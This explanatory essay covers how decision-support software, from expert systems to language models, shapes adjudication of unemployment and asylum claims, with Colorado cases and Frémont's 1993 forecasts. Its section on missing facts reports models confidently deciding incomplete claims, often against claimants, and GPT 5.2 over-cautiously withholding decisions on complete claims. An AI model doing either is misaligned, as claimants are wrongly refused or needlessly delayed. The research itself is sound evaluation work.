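# How automated decision support changes the way administrative adjudicators decide

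## Administrative decisions and the systems that assist them

In administrative adjudication, an official or tribunal member, instead of a court, applies the law to one person's case. Administrative adjudicators decide who receives an unemployment benefit, a visa, asylum or a disability pension. In the United States, they decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). As of 2017, injured veterans who appealed over disability benefits waited five to seven years on average.

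Agencies under this kind of pressure have turned to decision support, software that contributes to a decision a human still makes. Depending on the product, it presents the questions, summarises the file, recommends an outcome or drafts the decision. Each of these functions enters the adjudicator's work at a different point, which is easiest to see by following a single claim.

### One claim for unemployment benefit

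*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of language models in unemployment insurance, describes a hypothetical case under Colorado law. The claimant quit on 15 May, within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer attributed the cut to budget constraints and said it was permanent. The usual rate for the job in that area was $32 to $38 an hour. The case is difficult because unemployment insurance is meant for people who lose work through no fault of their own, and this claimant quit.

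In Colorado, an adjudicator called a deputy makes the first decision on the claim. The deputy has to find the rule that applies, which takes experience. Colorado's code on labor and employment is nearly 400,000 words long, and Magesh and colleagues repeat the story of a California adjudicator who still called himself the new guy after 17 years.

The deputy makes some findings by applying a closed rule, one that leaves no room for judgement. For example, the *Colorado Employment Security Act 2021* (Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, 2021) requires a claimant to have earned at least forty times the weekly benefit amount, or $2,500 if that is greater, during a fixed stretch of past employment (the base period). Someone due $500 a week needs $20,000 in wages, while someone due $50 needs $2,500, because forty times $50 is only $2,000.

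The pay cut falls under an open rule, which requires judgement in each case. The Act entitles a worker to a full award of benefits after an "unreasonable reduction" in the rate of pay, but sets no figure at which a reduction becomes unreasonable. The deputy must consider whether the employer cut pay for everyone in the same class or only for this worker, the general state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether others doing similar work agreed to the cut, and other factors may also count. Part of the rule is closed, since the loss of overtime pay or a shift differential does not qualify unless the employer had guaranteed it. Under the guidance Colorado's adjudicators use, the claimant must also have objected to the new pay and not accepted it. A separate list in the Act disqualifies workers who quit because they were dissatisfied with the industry's prevailing pay, so the deputy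 must also decide whether the complaint is about that or about the reduction.

The next step is to establish the facts. The claimant gives an account when filing, the agency notifies the employer, and the employer has seven calendar days to respond. Claimants often do not know which facts matter legally, and employers may give a conclusion without the details behind it. Magesh and colleagues shadowed adjudicators in Colorado and saw that many had built personal banks of questions over the years, for instance in Excel. An adjudicator would search the bank, paste a question into the case system and edit it to fit the claim.

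The deputy has to judge whether there are enough facts to decide the claim. The section of the Colorado Revised Statutes headed *Deputy's decision* requires a deputy whose information is not clearly adequate to seek the rest promptly. In the pay-cut claim, the deputy does not yet know whether colleagues took the same cut, whether the claimant objected before leaving, or how bad the employer's finances were. Gaps like these are normal. Afane and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in which adjudicators chose to look for more facts 87% of the time.

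Suppose the deputy learns from the answers that only this worker's pay fell, that the worker objected in writing, and that the firm was doing well. The deputy must weigh these facts against the factors listed in the rule, and most deputies would probably call a 29% cut unreasonable. If instead the whole workshop took the cut and stayed, a careful deputy could decide either way, and a colleague might disagree.

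Discretion is the legal or practical freedom to choose between outcomes or ways of reaching them. It overlaps with the judgement that an open rule needs, but the two are different. Once the deputy finds the cut unreasonable, for example, the Act requires the full award. Elsewhere the Act leaves the agency a choice. The agency *may* require a medical statement from someone who left work for health reasons, and it *may* take account of extenuating circumstances when a worker has dropped out of a treatment programme for alcohol use. Adjudicators also have practical freedom to decide how many questions to send and which leads to follow. An adjudicator who treats a policy as binding where the law requires a free judgement makes an error that lawyers call fettering.

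Last, the deputy writes the decision, which must contain findings of fact, conclusions of law and an order. These steps largely match the federal requirements. Mass Legal Services' *Adjudicator responsibilities* (2020), a chapter for Massachusetts adjudicators, lists those requirements as information from the claimant, from the employer and from others, correct application of law and policy, and the written determination.

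The deputy's decision is the initial determination, the first decision on a claim. Either side then has twenty calendar days to appeal to a hearing officer, who takes testimony and allows cross-examination. Further appeals go to the Industrial Claim Appeals Office, which works from the existing record, and then to the Colorado Court of Appeals, which accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. If an official fails to ask a question at the start or at the hearing, the omission is therefore hard to correct later. In *Ford v ICAO* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2026), the claimant had left CraneWorks for a better-paid job with a competitor, and then lost that job. Only CraneWorks fell within his base period, so a fixed rule about dates limited the deputy to considering how he had left CraneWorks. The deputy refused his claim because he had quit.

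### Three kinds of support

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules to facts that a user enters, and derives a conclusion. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, gives an example in the style of the 1980s: a person is a British citizen *if* the place of birth is the UK, *and* the date of birth is on or after the day the law took effect, *and* a parent was a British citizen on that date. The program asks for each fact, follows the branches, and gives a conclusion, often with the provisions behind it. Afane and colleagues describe early legal systems as decision trees with a node for every legally relevant fact, and note that such a system deferred when a fact was unavailable. An expert system helps the adjudicator find and apply the rule. It also affects which facts are gathered, because it determines which questions come up. A programmer could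 write Colorado's wage condition in one line. For "unreasonable", the programmer would have to leave the question to the deputy or write a more detailed rule than the legislature did.

A predictive score is an estimate, learned from past cases, of how likely something is in the present one. It is calculated from recorded data, such as wage history, dates, the employer and the outcomes of earlier claims, and is given as a number or a flag. It need not include any statement of the law. For the pay-cut claim, it might estimate the chance that the claimant has misreported wages, or that the deputy's decision would be overturned on appeal. Scores tend to be used before or after the adjudicator reasons through a case. Beforehand, they can be used for triage, sorting cases into groups that are handled differently. Afterward, they can pick out finished decisions for a second look. Magesh and colleagues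 mention that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to batch similar claims for review.

A generative tool is software built on a large language model, and its input and output are mostly text. It can be used at almost any step. The tool that Magesh and colleagues built with Colorado's labor department is used for fact-gathering. One component takes in the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. A second component then drafts questions for the claimant or the employer, which the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds to.

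Nevada chose a much later stage for its tool than Colorado did. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a tool, developed with Google, that compares the transcript of an appeal hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law. It then recommends an outcome to the adjudicator, who in Nevada is an appeals referee. The tool covers both applying the rule and writing the decision in a single step, whereas Colorado's helps with the questions.

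### Where support ends

Full automation means that an agency issues a decision without a human considering the case. The usual American cautionary example is Michigan, whose labor department deployed a system in 2013 to identify fraud in unemployment claims. According to Afane and colleagues, the system was not equipped to detect when information was insufficient and issued determinations anyway. Magesh and colleagues put the false accusations at more than 20,000, with fines as high as $100,000, while *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 40,000 accusations, 93% of them wrong.

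Nevada's tool counts as decision support, though it is close to full automation. In March 2026, when the state was about to start using it, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that no ruling would stand without the referee's sign-off. Officials expected the tool to take five minutes to produce a ruling and the human review to take another 10 to 30. Skip Daly, a state senator, doubted that the review would stay careful: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If a referee signed a ruling without reviewing it, the decision would count as fully automated, because no person would have considered the case.

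American law gives agencies another reason to keep a person in the process. Some federal rules reserve benefit determinations for merit staff, in practice civil servants, while others direct agencies to outsource their technology. Ho and colleagues argue that these rules together leave states unsure how much of a determination they may automate.

### Frémont's lecture of 1993

The question of how such systems affect decisions predates these products. Jacques Frémont, a professor of public law at the Université de Montréal, raised it about expert systems in a lecture at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto on 24 November 1993. The *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* published the lecture in its 1994 volume as *Computerized Administrative Decision Making and Fundamental Rights*.

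Frémont recognized that human adjudication was flawed. A Canadian commission of inquiry had estimated mistaken unemployment payments at $120 million for 1986, attributing 20% of them to clerical mistakes and 15% to wrong decisions by agents. Frémont thought that claimants had broad rights to an adequate process and a sound decision at the initial determination, and that software might serve both.

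He had almost nothing to observe, so he offered forecasts. He knew of three legal expert systems in Canada (Chomexpert, Nervous Shock Advisor and Logexpert), and as far as he knew, nobody had put any of them to commercial or administrative use. He knew of a few dozen systems abroad that were "probably in use", and his notes list a Norwegian one for housing aid and a Swedish one for social assistance. His forecasts covered both systems that help an adjudicator and systems that decide alone, and he did not always say which he meant.

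Frémont's first group of forecasts concerns the rules. He expected everyone to gain access to all the norms that bear on a case, including the case law, and to the expertise that the system's builders had put into it. Turning a norm into code would force its authors to refine it, making open-ended norms more precise but also more rigid. He saw this as a difficulty because legislators often leave norms indeterminate on purpose. He expected the coded version to form a further "coat" of norms on top of the official ones, and its legal status would be doubtful. Without legislative approval, which it might need, it might amount to an illegal delegation of rule-making power or to unofficial guidance that courts could not review. He also feared that the law could gradually freeze as a system gave the same answer in similar cases, with each answer reinforcing the last.

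He was mostly optimistic about the process. He expected new rules to be applied quickly and completely. Adjudicators would get through more files, faster and at lower cost, and the only errors would be the system's own. Claimants would have answers almost at once, often without a lawyer, and a refusal would show them what was missing from the claim. Where the system alone had made the initial determination, an appeal would have to go to a human, because the system would reach the same result if it reviewed its own decision. The one danger he saw was that a mistake in the system would be repeated across a great number of files. This made regular audits essential, but he knew of no audit procedure for legal systems.

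Frémont expected an expert system to give the same case the same answer in every region, although he wondered whether some regional variation might be worth keeping. The system would force the adjudicator to identify and consider all the relevant facts before deciding. Decisions would rest on those facts alone and would set out the provisions and precedents behind them, which would make them easier to challenge. Every appeal would also test the system. He placed discretion at the extreme limit of what an expert system could do. He did not rule out that engineers would one day reproduce it, but he asked whether a power that a machine exercised would still be discretion.

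The technology then developed unevenly. Leith, a critic of legal expert systems since the 1980s, writes that by 2000 most researchers had dropped the term for the more modest "decision support system". He dismisses the supposedly working examples as little better than "a list of boxes to tick". Nevertheless, rule-based programs came into use in benefit offices, including Dutch ones, where entitlement depends on many closed rules. Predictive scores followed. Ho and colleagues distinguish three waves of AI tools in American benefit agencies: fraud detection, then chatbots that answer claimants' questions, then help with adjudication itself. The surge in claims during the pandemic pushed states to experiment. By 2026 generative tools were in use on live cases, including asylum files in the UK. Nevada's generative tool had taken longer than planned. In tests on old appeals it had sometimes referred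 to the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, faults that the agency's director said his staff had since fixed.

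## What happens to a legal rule when it is coded

Coding a legal rule means turning the words of a statute into conditions that a program can test. The result is a rule base, the set of rules from which an expert system draws its conclusions. Coders long treated this work as literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers now question the literal approach and are trying different strategies of interpretation. These researchers are right to question it, because a coder interprets the law at every stage, including those that look clerical.

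### From statute to rule base

The coder begins by listing the rule's conditions. In the Colorado pay-cut claim, the worker must have earned enough in the base period, the employer must have reduced the rate of pay, the reduction must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it. The last condition comes from guidance, so a coder who includes it gives that guidance the same force as the Act.

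Conditions can also appear outside the main text of a law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded the Korean rule that decides whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise, then compared the results with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. A transitional provision, printed after the main text, let some firms keep their old status until 31 March 2018. Adding that provision to the code raised agreement with the disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90%.

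Next, the coder defines each term, which requires interpretation even when the rule is numerical. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's Practical Ethics blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers independently wrote programs to enforce speed limits, using sensor data from one hour-long commute. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The post attributes this variation to the programmers' legal interpretations and assumptions.

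Terms about conduct are harder to code. Suppose the coder must define when a worker has accepted a change in working conditions. The Colorado Industrial Claim Appeals Office's *Law Library* (2019), a digest of cases, includes two on this question. One claimant worked for seven months after her workload grew, took a raise in that time, and was held to have accepted the new conditions. Another stayed for six months after losing his post as an assistant supervisor, but he had not accepted the change, because he had filed a grievance and a lawsuit. A time limit in the code would not account for what each worker did during those months.

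Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, explains that a coder who follows each term to its definition will eventually reach a term that the legislation does not define. The program must then prompt the user for the answer, or the coder must add rules from case law, official guidance or an expert's experience.

The order of the questions matters if the program stops at the first decisive answer. Colorado's Act lists reasons for a full award and reasons for disqualification, and a worker may have quit for a reason on each list, such as a pay cut and the industry's low pay. According to the Colorado digest, a separation can have more than one proximate cause, and the hearing officer must determine which. A program that checks the disqualifications first and stops at the first match makes that determination before the hearing officer considers the case.

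Finally, the coder chooses what happens when an answer is missing. If nobody has said whether colleagues took the same cut, the program can treat the blank as "no", which helps the claimant, treat it as "yes", which helps the employer, or withhold a conclusion. Afane and colleagues instructed language models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough unless the case stated otherwise. But if the case did not mention a factor that the statute required the adjudicator to consider, their system was to treat the omission as a gap that prevented a decision. Withholding a decision makes sense while the deputy can still ask about the missing factor, but less sense once the inquiries are over. In a Colorado case on unsatisfactory working conditions, the court held that missing evidence about other workers did not bar an award if the remaining evidence was sufficient.

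Legal training does not remove these differences. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding legislation*, had legally trained participants code parts of Australia's Copyright Act, and they recommend checking the code by both manual and automated methods. According to Bae, earlier work on the same Act found that such coders diverged unless they first agreed on the key terms. Agreement makes the code consistent, but the coders may still share a mistake, so Bae looked for records that someone else had produced. On one contested point in the transitional provision, the companies' disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results. That is decent support, but it shows how companies understood the law, and a court could disagree with them.

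### A 25% test for pay cuts

In the Colorado example, the claimant's pay fell from $35 to $25 an hour, a cut of 28.6%. If a coder replaced "unreasonable" with a minimum cut of 25%, a hypothetical figure that does not appear in Colorado's Act, anyone whose pay fell from $35 to $26.25 or less would qualify. That includes the claimant. A worker whose pay fell from $35 to $26.60, a cut of 24%, would not qualify, whatever the circumstances.

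If the employer cut only this worker's pay while the firm and the state's economy were both doing well, a deputy applying the Act could well find the 24% cut unreasonable. Under the coded rule, the deputy no longer considers who else took the cut, whether they agreed to it, the economy or the employer's finances. The coded rule can also err in the opposite direction, because a 28.6% cut qualifies even if the whole workshop accepted it to keep the firm in business.

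The deputy can also no longer consider factors that nobody listed in advance. In *Rulon v. Industrial Commission* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 1986), an employer cut a worker's pay for poor performance without first telling her that her work was unsatisfactory, so she had no chance to improve and keep the higher rate. The court held that the lack of notice made the reduction unreasonable. The Act does not list notice as a factor, and no percentage could reflect it.

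A 25% threshold still needs interpretation. Two successive cuts of 15% reduce a pay rate of $35 to about $25.29. Neither cut reaches 25% of the previous rate, but together they reduce the original rate by 27.8%. Washington State, whose legislature did enact a 25% test, needed a regulation to deal with questions like this. The Washington Administrative Code's *Reduction in compensation of twenty-five percent or more* (2004) counts all reductions since the start of the base period, excludes temporary raises, and requires that the employer caused the reduction.

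In *Maria C. Sherry v. State of Washington, Employment Security Department*, a 2021 appeal, the parties disagreed about what "compensation" meant. Sherry ran a Rite Aid store on a salary of $47,850. After her assistant manager was dismissed, her hours rose from 50 a week to between 65 and 70, but her salary stayed the same. Her pay per hour therefore fell by 23% at 65 hours and by 28.6% at 70. Judge Worswick held that her compensation was her annual salary, which had not fallen, and she received no benefits.

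### Frémont's argument, premise by premise

Frémont forecasts that open rules will become more rigid when they are coded, because coding demands precision. Legislators left some of those rules open on purpose, so coding can change the law that adjudicators apply even though no legislature has amended it.

The first premise holds for any term that the program works out itself, but not for an open term that it hands back to the adjudicator. Even where the premise holds, greater precision does not always mean less dispute. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that translating law into code moves the problem of ambiguity into another dimension instead of solving it. Sherry's case fits this description because a fixed percentage replaced an argument about good cause with one about compensation.

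The second premise is the weakest, because a precise rule can be rigid in only one direction. California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 500*, a chapter of the state employment department's manual, quotes a comment to a state regulation on this point. When an employer transfers or demotes a worker, a pay cut of 20% or more is enough by itself to give good cause for leaving. A smaller cut can still be enough, but the adjudicator then weighs such things as the worker's other job prospects, the commute and the loss of seniority. In the manual's examples, the state's appeals board accepted a cut of 20.96% as sufficient by itself, but it considered the other circumstances before refusing benefits after cuts of about 11% and 10.5%. A coder could copy this design by having the program find good cause for cuts of 20% or more and leave smaller cuts to the adjudicator.

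Bench-Capon gives a more general reason for preferring the one-way design. Past cases and guidance supply conditions that are sufficient for an open term to apply, but never a complete list of them. His example is the British rule that a late benefit claim needs "good cause". Being confined to the house by sickness counts, unless the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably be expected to send the claim in. Case law might establish that a 12-year-old could be expected to post it and a three-year-old could not, but that would not settle the claim of someone who lives only with a six-year-old. An open rule becomes closed when the coder treats the known answers as the only ones, and coding the rule precisely does not in itself require this. Frémont himself warned against restricting a norm to "a catalogue of pre-collected facts".

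The third premise depends on the statute, and it holds in Colorado. The Act requires the agency to consider the listed factors without limiting itself to them. The court in *Albaitis v. Industrial Commission* held that a closed list of reasons would defeat the legislature's intent by denying benefits to people whose situations did not fit the list.

Washington's legislature eventually chose the opposite, a closed list of good causes for quitting a job. In the 1950s the state's courts judged each resignation case by case. Later the statute listed good causes without making clear whether the list was complete. The agency treated it as complete and refused benefits to two workers who had left employers they found abusive, as HeraldNet's *State Supreme Court faults Washington's good cause unemployment law* reported. The state supreme court held in 2008 that the list was not exclusive, and in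 2009 the legislature made it exclusive, with eleven reasons. *Without Good Cause* (2021), a law review comment, argues that the change has disqualified thousands of people, some of whom left work for reasons consistent with the Act's purpose, and calls for a return to an open standard. A coder who writes a closed list for Washington is following the legislature, but the same code would change the law in Colorado, where the list is open.

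Frémont's conclusion that coding can change a legal rule therefore holds, but coding does not always do so. The change depends on the coder giving an open term an exhaustive definition when the statute was intended to leave that term open.

### Manuals and questions left open

One objection is that agencies made rules rigid long before they had software. Washington's agency treated an open-ended list as exhaustive without using a program. A manual can also have the effect Frémont feared. California's Benefit Determination Guide runs to eight volumes, which California EDD's *Preface PR 5* describes as "definitive discussions" of unemployment law for the staff who decide claims.

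A manual and a program show the adjudicator different things. An adjudicator who looks up pay cuts in the California manual finds the 20% figure beside a statement that most wage reductions require weighing all the factors, with worked cases on both sides. In the hypothetical Colorado program, the adjudicator enters two wages and sees a result. The designer could also display the reasoning and the excluded factors, but the program doesn't need them to run.

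The other objection is that a system can leave "unreasonable" for the adjudicator to judge, which would almost entirely meet Frémont's concern. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar view among Australian commentators, that rules that spell out exactly what to do are easy to code, while those that call for judgement need a person to decide. But the program then gives no help with the hardest part of the claim. The wording of the screen also matters. If it had four boxes for the four listed factors and no space for anything else, the deputy in *Rulon* would have nowhere to record that the employer gave no warning.

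### The legal status of the coded rule

If Colorado's labor department coded the 25% test into its software, the test's legal effect would depend on how the department had adopted it. As a guideline, it could inform deputies but not bind them. A deputy would still have to be free to find a 24% cut unreasonable, and a deputy who treated 25% as final would be failing to exercise the judgement that the Act requires.

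A regulation binds adjudicators, but the agency needs legal authority to make one. Washington's definitions for its 25% rule cite the statutes that authorise them and give a filing date and an effective date. They are also public, so Sherry could argue in court that the definition of compensation was circular. The judge conceded that it was somewhat circular but ruled against her. Colorado could not copy Washington's rule by regulation. Washington's legislature chose the 25% itself, whereas Colorado's told the agency to consider several factors, and a regulation that removed those factors would probably conflict with the Act.

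The remaining possibility is that the test is binding in practice but has no legal authority. That looks like the illegal delegation Frémont had in mind, since a programmer would have settled a question that the legislature gave the agency to answer case by case.

Later writers mostly agree that code should rank below the statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes pairing legal provisions with programmable clauses, each of which would have only the authority that the enacting legislation gave it. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) discusses a New Zealand report from the same year that concluded that coded rules "should remain subordinate to legislation". The report opposed enacting code as law, partly because judges could not interpret code as they interpret language and so could not perform their constitutional role.

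If code ranks below the statute, an adjudicator who notices a conflict must follow the statute, but the conflict is hard to notice. Frémont observed that a coded norm might exist without any wording, and he wanted everyone to have full access to such systems. A published sentence giving the 25% figure would be enough for a claimant's lawyer to challenge the pay-cut rule.

### Leith's critique and Bench-Capon's defence

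Leith doubts that the law has a settled core to code, which is a more basic objection than hardening. He describes law as "agonistic", meaning that legal positions take shape against opposing positions, and lawyers constantly reinterpret the rules as they fit them to disputed facts. A formal rule base is static by comparison. He draws on interviews with barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above that of the substantive rules. One barrister thought that the success of almost every case depended on the judge.

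Leith also blames designers for neglecting their users. The designer of a sentencing system for magistrates believed it would free them to concentrate on matters within their discretion, but it never got past the demonstration stage. Leith doubts that magistrates wanted a program to tell them what to do, or that technical law was the difficult part of their work.

Bench-Capon had answered part of this critique two decades earlier. He argued that court cases give a misleading picture because they reach court only when there is something to dispute. Most decisions about benefits and tax apply established law, and the people who make them often have no legal qualifications. He thought "shallow" rules were enough for this work, meaning working rules that experts distil from statutes and cases without modelling the reasons or social facts behind them.

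His main evidence was a system in the UK Department of Social Security that helped clerks tell people what retirement pension to expect. It handled more than 300,000 cases a year and paid back its development cost in less than a year. The manual process had gone wrong because the rules were complicated, interacted with each other and included some that clerks rarely needed and often overlooked. The terms in the rules were not hard to apply. People who had worked abroad were harder to assess, so the designers left those cases to humans.

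The pension system is a counterexample to Leith's claim that supposedly working systems went unused, but it is weak evidence about open rules. It produced forecasts for letters and did not determine claims, and by Bench-Capon's own account it required no judgement and could have been an ordinary computer program. Leith might fairly reply that such a system never contained legal expertise.

A second system, the Latent Damage Adviser, dealt with a complex British statute. One of its developers estimated that it cut the time a lawyer spent on a problem from 5–10 hours to 5–10 minutes. It did so by guiding the lawyer through the relevant rules and leaving the specifically legal reasoning to them.

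Bench-Capon's argument is stronger for closed rules. A program can check Colorado's wage condition, and most disagreement about it will concern the wage records. For "unreasonable", Leith's description is closer to the truth, since the worker and the employer will contest both the facts and their weight. One claim can contain both kinds of rule, which creates a problem for an agency. Bench-Capon insisted that organisations detect non-routine cases and handle them outside the system. Foreign employment was an easy sign to look for. A pay cut without warning is harder to spot because the claim looks ordinary until someone asks whether the worker was warned.

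### Rules without fixed code

A language model can apply an open term without anyone defining it first. Given the Act, the guidance and an account of the pay cut, it can discuss the employer's finances, the treatment of colleagues and the missing warning together. Afane and colleagues see this as the main advantage over the old expert systems, although the models they tested often decided claims despite missing facts. They also describe adjudication guides as something like soft rules, which list the relevant facts but leave the reader to weigh them.

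This avoids the 25% cliff, at least in principle. But the model still interprets "unreasonable" each time it answers, and no line of code records the interpretation. A reviewer can read the instructions and the model's explanation, but these may not reveal a consistent tendency across cases. Bae cites a test of nine models on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the introduction of the Civil Code, in which the models strongly favoured the newer law. In a conventional rule base, a reviewer could have checked the date on which the new law replaced the old.

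Agencies can also have a language model write the code, which again gives people a text they can inspect. Bae had four models write versions of the Korean rule. In exploratory comparisons, giving the models the right provisions helped less when Bae scored the results against the companies' disclosures than against Bae's own rule, though part of this difference came from how the comparison worked. A model's code can thus look better than it is when it reflects the grader's own reading of the law.

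When the model applies the rule directly, an agency has to test the model's answers instead of reading the rule in code. It could submit the same pay-cut claim with the wage at $27, $26.50, $26 and so on, then repeat the series after changing the employer's finances or the treatment of colleagues. If the answer always changed near the same wage, the model would be applying a threshold that nobody had written.

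## How systems change fact-finding

Frémont expected an expert system to make the adjudicator identify and consider every relevant fact before deciding. That is plausible for a program that cannot reach a conclusion until someone has entered each fact. Software can also affect which questions the claimant has to answer, which parts of the file the adjudicator reads, and whether the adjudicator thinks there is enough information to decide. A tool can help with one of these and make another worse.

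### Asking the questions

In the Colorado pay-cut claim, a deputy working from memory could forget to ask whether the worker objected to the new wage, but an expert system with a rule about objections would not finish until the deputy had entered the answer. Frémont's forecast is close to true for facts that appear in the rule base, because the system is designed to require them.

It fails for facts the builders did not anticipate, such as the employer's failure to warn the worker in *Rulon*. The deputy could still ask about a warning, but has little reason to when the screen looks complete.

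A required field makes the deputy enter an answer, but it does not ensure that the deputy considers the fact. If the employer's reply did not mention other workers, a deputy in a hurry might enter "no" under "Did colleagues take the same cut?" to get to the next screen, and the program would then treat that guess as a finding.

Generative tools don't depend on a fixed list, so Colorado's question-drafting tool can suggest a follow-up question that no programmer foresaw. But the adjudicator doesn't have to ask it, and it may be the wrong question. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a test built on logic and mathematics problems that are each missing a piece of information. Models that could solve the complete problems chose the right clarifying question only 40–50% of the time. They also cite MediQ, a simulation of medical consultations, in which telling models to ask questions lowered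 their performance by 11% compared with having them diagnose immediately. Neither test involved benefit claims, so both are weak evidence of how such a tool would perform in a benefit office.

### Deciding with facts missing

An adjudicator also has to know when to stop asking questions and decide. In an experiment published in April 2026, Afane and colleagues tested whether language models detect that a claim is not ready for a decision. They worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions on the state's unemployment law, using the department's training materials for adjudicators. Some questions were about the law in general, and others described a claim and asked whether the person was eligible.

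In 56% of the questions, the researchers left out between one and four critical facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". The remaining questions contained every fact needed for a decision. In one example, a worker was dismissed for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription, a situation for which the law sets five requirements. The models reached the right result when given facts on all five, but standard models still decided the claim when the researchers withheld one.

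The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. The four platforms averaged 87% accuracy on complete cases and 15% on cases with missing facts. Lack of access to Colorado law does not explain these results, because each platform received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance along with the question.

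Accuracy was lowest when few facts were missing. With one fact missing, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each recognised the omission in 7% of cases. GPT 5.2 had the best result of any platform under the standard prompt, recognising the omissions in 70% of cases with four facts missing. The errors also tended to go against the claimant. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

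The standard prompt probably contributed to these scores. It included the instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and did not mention the option of withholding an answer. So 15% is a poor estimate of what the models could do, but a reasonable estimate of what a busy adjudicator would get from typing an ordinary question.

The researchers then gave three of the platforms fuller instructions to check each statutory requirement, assume no unstated facts about the disputed issues, and answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing.

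| Platform | Complete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, fuller instructions | Missing facts, standard prompt | Missing facts, fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

All three models improved on cases with missing facts, but GPT 5.2 over-corrected and began to withhold decisions on claims that were ready to decide. Gemini 3's score on complete cases fell by only two points. Sonnet 4.5's rose by six, but it still missed more than half of the gaps. GPT 5.2 over-corrected more when the researchers told it to look for gaps and also used established prompting techniques, such as having several copies of the model debate the answer. It then recognised 84–96% of the incomplete cases but got only 50–74% of the complete ones right.

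### Listing the gaps first

Afane and colleagues propose a remedy called SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), which prevents the model from deciding a claim until it has compared the facts with a list of requirements. The system first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance, without drawing conclusions from them. Three agents, each a separate run of a language model with its own instructions, then work in sequence.

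The first agent turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, factors to consider and principles from case law. For the pay-cut claim, the list would include whether the cut was unreasonable, whether the worker objected, and whether colleagues took the same cut.

The second agent compares each item with the account of the claim. If the account clearly satisfies an item, the agent marks it as satisfied and quotes the passage. Otherwise it marks the item as unaddressed and judges whether the gap matters. Under the agent's instructions, for example, a question about the severity of misconduct requires facts about its frequency, extent and intent, and a conflict between the worker's account and the employer's on a decisive point counts as a gap. In the pay-cut claim, the agent should mark the items on colleagues and on the worker's objection as unaddressed.

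The third agent reviews the work of the other two and can overturn it. The system proposes a determination unless this agent finds a critical gap, in which case the system returns "inconclusive" and lists what is missing. The deputy could use that list to write to the employer.

SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, was right in 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. Separating the tasks accounts for part of the gain. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75% when a single agent did all three jobs, and to 70% when the researchers merged the reviewer with the fact-checker.

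Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in real offices because adjudicators there sought more facts in 87% of claims, well above the share of incomplete cases in the test. This holds against the standard prompts, but SPEC's advantage over GPT 5.2 with the fuller instructions would shrink. If 87% of claims were incomplete and the accuracy rates stayed the same, GPT 5.2 would be right about 87% of the time, two points behind SPEC instead of nine. GPT 5.2's extra caution would do less harm overall but would still delay people whose claims were complete.

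The test cases were also tidier than real ones. The researchers removed facts from complete stories, whereas a real file may contain a vague answer or a fact whose relevance the parties dispute. SPEC accepts any statement that nothing else in the file contradicts, so it can establish that the file contains a statement on each point, but the adjudicator must still judge whether the statement is true.

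No adjudicators used the systems in the experiment. A list of gaps might prompt a deputy to send better questions, but the deputy might equally ask only about the listed items. In the 11% of incomplete cases that SPEC got wrong, a deputy who trusted the output might stop looking too early. Frémont's forecast was about adjudicators' behaviour, so the 89% figure supports it only indirectly. A language model can list the facts he wanted adjudicators to consider, but nobody has yet shown that adjudicators consider more facts when they have the list.

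Newer models have replaced the ones in this test and may recognise gaps better without help, but progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee this. Afane and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Larger models did no better on it, and training for reasoning made models worse.

### The Home Office pilots

Fact-finding in an asylum claim depends heavily on one interview. The claimant describes the persecution they fled, and an official at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, later decides whether to believe the account and whether the claimant would be at risk on return. The interview transcript can exceed 50 pages. The official also needs the ministry's country policy notes, which describe conditions in the claimant's country.

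The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports pilots of two generative AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) produces a short summary of the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises country information. Neither tool recommends an outcome. The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units. Some officials used the tool and others worked as usual, and all logged their own cases.

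| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period, 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |
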